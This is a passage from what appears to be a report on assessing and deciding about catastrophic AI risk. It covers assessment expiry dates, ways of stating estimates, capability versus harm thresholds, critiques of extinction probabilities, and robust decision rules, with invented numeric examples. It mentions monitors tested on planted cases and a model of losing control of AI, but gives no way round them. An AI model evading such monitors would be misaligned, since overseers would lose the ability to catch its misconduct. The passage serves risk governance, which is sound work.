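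The team will notice these events more easily if it records its assumptions in a form that somebody can check. For example, "The monitor catches at least 95% of planted cases in the monthly test" will trigger a review in the first month that the result is 90%, while "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague to trigger one. The team can also add predictions about the next few months, such as how well a new model will perform on a test or how many incidents the monitors will find, and score them at the start of the next assessment. A team that has been wrong about most of its short-term predictions should also widen its ranges for the catastrophe.

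An assessment needs an expiry date even if no trigger occurs. Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months, but with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a report can be badly out of date by the time the next one appears. The August report described the company's models as of 15 July. METR published its second review of that report on 5 November, 113 days after the July date, which at that rate is long enough for time horizons to double.

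A team can work out an assessment's expiry date from its own argument. Suppose it argues that a model can't cause a certain harm because the model completes tasks of at most 10 hours, and the harm would need about 40. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach 40 hours in 7.2 months. If the outside review takes four months, decision-makers can rely on the reviewed assessment for about three. If progress is twice as fast, models will reach 40 hours after 3.6 months, before the review is finished. The company would then need to start the review while it is still writing the assessment, or set the expiry date by the faster rate.

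## Making decisions with an uncertain estimate

After the checks, someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or stop. That person will probably not read the whole assessment. Its usefulness to them depends on how the team reports its result and whether anyone set a limit beforehand to compare it with.

### From a single word to a safety case

The shortest way to state an estimate is with a word such as "low". A word is quick to read and doesn't imply false precision, but people interpret it differently. When Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers learned the direction of the change but not its size. A manager can use words to rank risks roughly if the same people rated all of them, but can't add the risks up or weigh them against the cost of a safeguard.

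With a band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", an official can compare very different hazards and see whether a risk is far above or below a limit. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine bands of likelihood and six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. The British government's National Risk Register similarly puts pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid, as Touzet and colleagues describe. Bands are less helpful near their edges, where two almost equal risks can get different labels.

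A decision-maker can use a full probability distribution to calculate the expected harm and the chance that harm will exceed any given amount, but the team has to make more assumptions to produce one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) repeat Manski's earlier principle that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. They use the term "incredible certitude" for firm answers that researchers reach through assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. A team whose evidence supports only a range should report that range instead of a full distribution.

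A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator can question each claim and see which evidence it depends on. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate likelihood or severity, and therefore recommend using a risk model's results as evidence within the case.

The evidence can also include pass-or-fail tests that need no probability. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst AI harms, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its design the way engineers can work out an aircraft's climb from physics. For now, such tests are more practical for the environment a model runs in. A company could require, for instance, that agents in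 a cybersecurity test stay cut off from the internet even if one layer of isolation fails.

### One estimate on both sides of a limit

Suppose a regulator's limit for a certain catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a team's simulation gives these results:

| Share of simulation runs | Yearly chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 500 |

The median is 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the limit. The mean is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.000221, or about 1 in 4,500, which is more than twice the limit. The 95th percentile is 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit. A company that wants to release the model could quote the median and its critics could quote the 95th percentile, and both would describe the simulation correctly.

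For most decisions, the mean is the best of the three. If the simulation describes the team's uncertainty properly, the mean is the team's overall probability that the catastrophe will happen next year. The median would stay the same even if the worst tenth of the runs gave a chance of 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 500. But about 90% of the mean comes from that worst tenth, where the evidence is usually weakest. If those runs gave 1 in 5,000, the mean would fall to about 1 in 24,000 and the model would pass. A regulator who wants a margin for such errors could use the 95th percentile. The regulator should announce its choice of statistic together with the limit, before anyone knows the results.

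### Limits on capability and limits on harm

Many AI developers divide risk into tiers and attach a response to each. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If no safeguard can bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it. The tiers are meant to make developers commit to a response before they have a finished product and a reason to relax the rule.

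In practice, most developers define their limits by what a model can do. A typical limit requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer can test for this before release without guessing how many people would try to make one. However, Jackson and colleagues find the phrase too vague to enforce consistently. If a trial suggests that a model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, one company could call that meaningful and another could disagree.

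Under a fixed limit on harm, the same test result could be acceptable or far too high, depending on how many groups attempt an attack. Suppose society accepts at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack each year from a model. If five groups a year make a serious attempt and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of attacks without the model is 0.0005 a year. The model could triple the chance of success before reaching this limit. If there are 50 attempts a year, the expected number without the model is 0.005, and an increase of only 20% would reach the limit.

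For decades, nuclear regulators have had a benchmark for harm. In the United States it is one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, or an average of one per century for 100 reactors. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the French figure is ten times stricter, and that British regulators rely less on numbers and expect operators to reduce the risk until further reductions would be disproportionately expensive.

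Behrens and Özcan say operators must show they meet the American figure. But a Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy paper calls it a subsidiary goal, and says that safety goals are not for decisions about specific licences. In 1996 the commission's advisory committee recommended making it a fundamental goal and using the safety goals to derive guidelines for individual plants. So even for reactors, whose pumps and valves have known failure rates, the regulator was reluctant to use a single number to decide whether a plant could run.

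A regulator enforcing a comparable limit for AI would first need a unit to replace the reactor-year. If ten companies each run three models, and each model has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the total annual risk is about 1 in 333. The regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, or accept that the total rises with every new model. It would also need to define the harm as precisely as engineers define core damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies severity almost that precisely but gives no probability.

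The companies would then have to use an agreed method, since otherwise each could choose the one that gave it the lowest estimate. The method would also have to produce a cautious upper estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current risk models may not do this, because adding up the risks from an incomplete list of scenarios gives only a lower bound.

Finally, someone independent would have to check the result and be able to stop a release. Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they stay within it. For AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Caputo and colleagues call the level of acceptable risk a political question that governments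 have largely left to the companies. They suggest that surveys, or studies of the risks people already accept, could help answer it.

Until these conditions exist, capability limits are the more practical trigger, but a developer should publish the harm calculation behind each limit. Outsiders could then object if, for example, the developer had assumed five attempts a year when 50 was more realistic.

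### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Some critics think policymakers should not use such calculations for the largest harms. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

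One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is induction, or reasoning from past cases. It fails because no past event resembles such a catastrophe closely enough, which is known as the reference class problem. Another way is deduction from a theory. For asteroids the two methods work together, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. Such estimates also don't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

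That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guessing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

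A good track record doesn't solve this, in their view, because scores hardly penalise forecasters for overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

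This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test made up only of rare events would be much quicker. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. Organisers could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the truth is 1 in a million. They still couldn't tell whether skill with other rare events carries over to AI, which is the more serious part of the objection.

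Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it can't meet that duty with a number nobody can explain. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, to companies using them privately, or to forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as test results or economic effects. For governments they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

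### Which uses of numbers survive

One argument for stating a probability is that a decision implies one whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing €100 billion. A government that compares expected costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an implied probability is no better supported than a stated one. But then inaction is no better supported than action. A reader commenting on their essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but someone who gives more weight to protecting people from harm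 could put the burden on developers, and evidence about forecasting wouldn't settle which of them is right.

Another advantage of an explicit number is that other people can criticise it. A minister could ask someone to look for errors in a formula such as the one in the bow-tie model of losing control of AI, but couldn't do that with the word "serious". Touzet and colleagues warn, however, that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, so a team should always publish the calculation along with the result.

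Decision-makers often need only a ranking of safeguards. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly harm from AI-assisted attacks at €2 million and another puts it at €200 million. In both, safeguard A prevents half of the harm, B a fifth and C a twentieth, so A ranks first either way. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign. But this agreement doesn't show whether A is worth buying. If A costs €10 million a year, it would cost more than the €1 million of harm it prevents under the first model, but much less than the €100 million it prevents under the second.

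Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to multiplying an extinction probability by the number of lives at stake to justify a policy, and they are right about this. With eight billion people, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% gives about 30 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 3% gives 240 million. Even a probability of 1 in a million gives 8,000. Almost any estimate would justify very expensive measures, so the calculation does little to help policymakers choose between those measures.

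Their argument is much weaker against estimates for narrower harms, such as ransomware, where records cover several steps and experiments can measure others. Numbers are also useful for ranking safeguards, finding which input deserves more research, and applying a limit when the whole plausible range lies on one side of it. In these cases the decision stays the same even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, and the team can check this before relying on the estimate.

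### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Many decisions about AI are also about when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures that may then be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm comes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this argument, which included the point that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

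Opponents of early action succeeded in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. A group of 17 researchers took a more moderate position, asking for strong evidence only before governments make major commitments.

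Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that a particular demand for evidence is mistaken.

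Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. California's later law, SB 53, consists largely of such rules. People who disagree about the size of the risk can support these rules because the rules cost fairly little if the risk is small and provide information if it is large. But a reporting rule won't stop a dangerous release, and it comes too late if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

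Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safeguards based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence is unrealistic when the harm would be severe. The company therefore defers addressing some risks that depend on abilities AI doesn't yet have. It argues that safeguards are easier to design once people know how an ability will arise, and that AI progress doesn't usually come in large jumps if the resources going into it grow steadily.

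The same paper acknowledges that progress may accelerate, so a developer that defers a risk has to compare the time between the first warning sign and the harm becoming possible with the time needed to build a safeguard. If the first warning sign would appear seven months before a model could do the harm, and the safeguard takes a year to build, the developer must start building five months before the warning. Some companies make "if-then commitments", which specify what they will do if a model reaches a certain ability. These let a company plan early and act later, but they work only if the safeguard is ready when the condition is met.

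### Precaution and robust choices

When people can't agree on a probability, they can still use decision rules that don't require one. Dominitz and Manski first discard any option if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Almost nobody disputes this step, but it usually leaves several options, and no rule for choosing among them is best in all circumstances.

Under a precautionary rule, a severe harm counts as possible until evidence rules it out, and whoever wants to go ahead has to provide that evidence. Several developers did something like this in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In the strictest version of the rule, called maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

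Robust decision-making means looking for an option with acceptable results across many scenarios. One way is to calculate regret, the difference between an option's result in a scenario and the best result any option could have achieved there. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policies across 100 model structures. The rule favours faster emissions cuts there, so a robust choice is not necessarily a compromise between the extremes.

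Suppose a company has three options for a new model: release it to everyone, release it only to vetted users for the first year, or hold it back for a year. These invented figures show the net benefit to society over that year in millions of euros, depending on how much the model helps attackers:

| Option | No real help | Some help | Great help | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
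| Release to everyone | 1,000 | −200 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Vetted users only | 700 | 500 | −800 | −800 | 800 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Each option is best in one scenario, so none can be ruled out at the start. Under maximin, the company would hold the model back, because its worst result would then be zero. Under the regret rule, it would release the model to vetted users. That option falls €300 million short of the best result if the model gives attackers no real help and €800 million short if it helps them greatly, whereas holding back could cost €1 billion in lost benefits. If the company instead set a limit, such as no loss above €1 billion in any scenario, both holding back and releasing to vetted users would meet it, and releasing to vetted users would do better than holding back in two of the three scenarios.

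The company can also work out which probabilities would change the decision. For simplicity, we leave out the middle scenario and let *p* be the chance that the model greatly helps attackers. Releasing to everyone has the highest expected benefit if *p* is below about 3%, and holding back has the highest if *p* is above about 47%. Between those values, releasing only to vetted users is best. Two people who estimate *p* at 5% and 40% should therefore make the same decision, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

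The regret rule still depends on the list of scenarios. If the team adds one in which criminals take over vetted accounts and cause a net loss of €5 billion, the largest regret for that option rises to €5 billion, and holding back becomes the better choice. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier climate study for assuming without good reason that one of six climate models was correct. Robust decision-making removes the need to agree on how likely the scenarios are, but the team still has to estimate how much harm each would cause.

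If the feared harm never comes, strict precaution costs society €1 billion in this example, while releasing to vetted users costs €300 million. Over ten harmless models, the totals would be €10 billion and €3 billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says for similar reasons that maximin decisions are often too conservative. The costs of delay are also easy to overlook, because patients who would have benefited from a delayed model usually never find out.

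Both costs fall if the company reviews its decision before the year ends. If benefits arrive evenly over the year and the company opens the model to everyone after four months, limiting it to vetted users for those months costs €100 million, compared with about €333 million for holding it back. But four months without incident among vetted users are weak evidence about what attackers would do, so the company should also run new tests before it opens access. If it publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run a copy, it can't withdraw them later, so it should have stronger evidence before publishing them than before opening access through its own servers.
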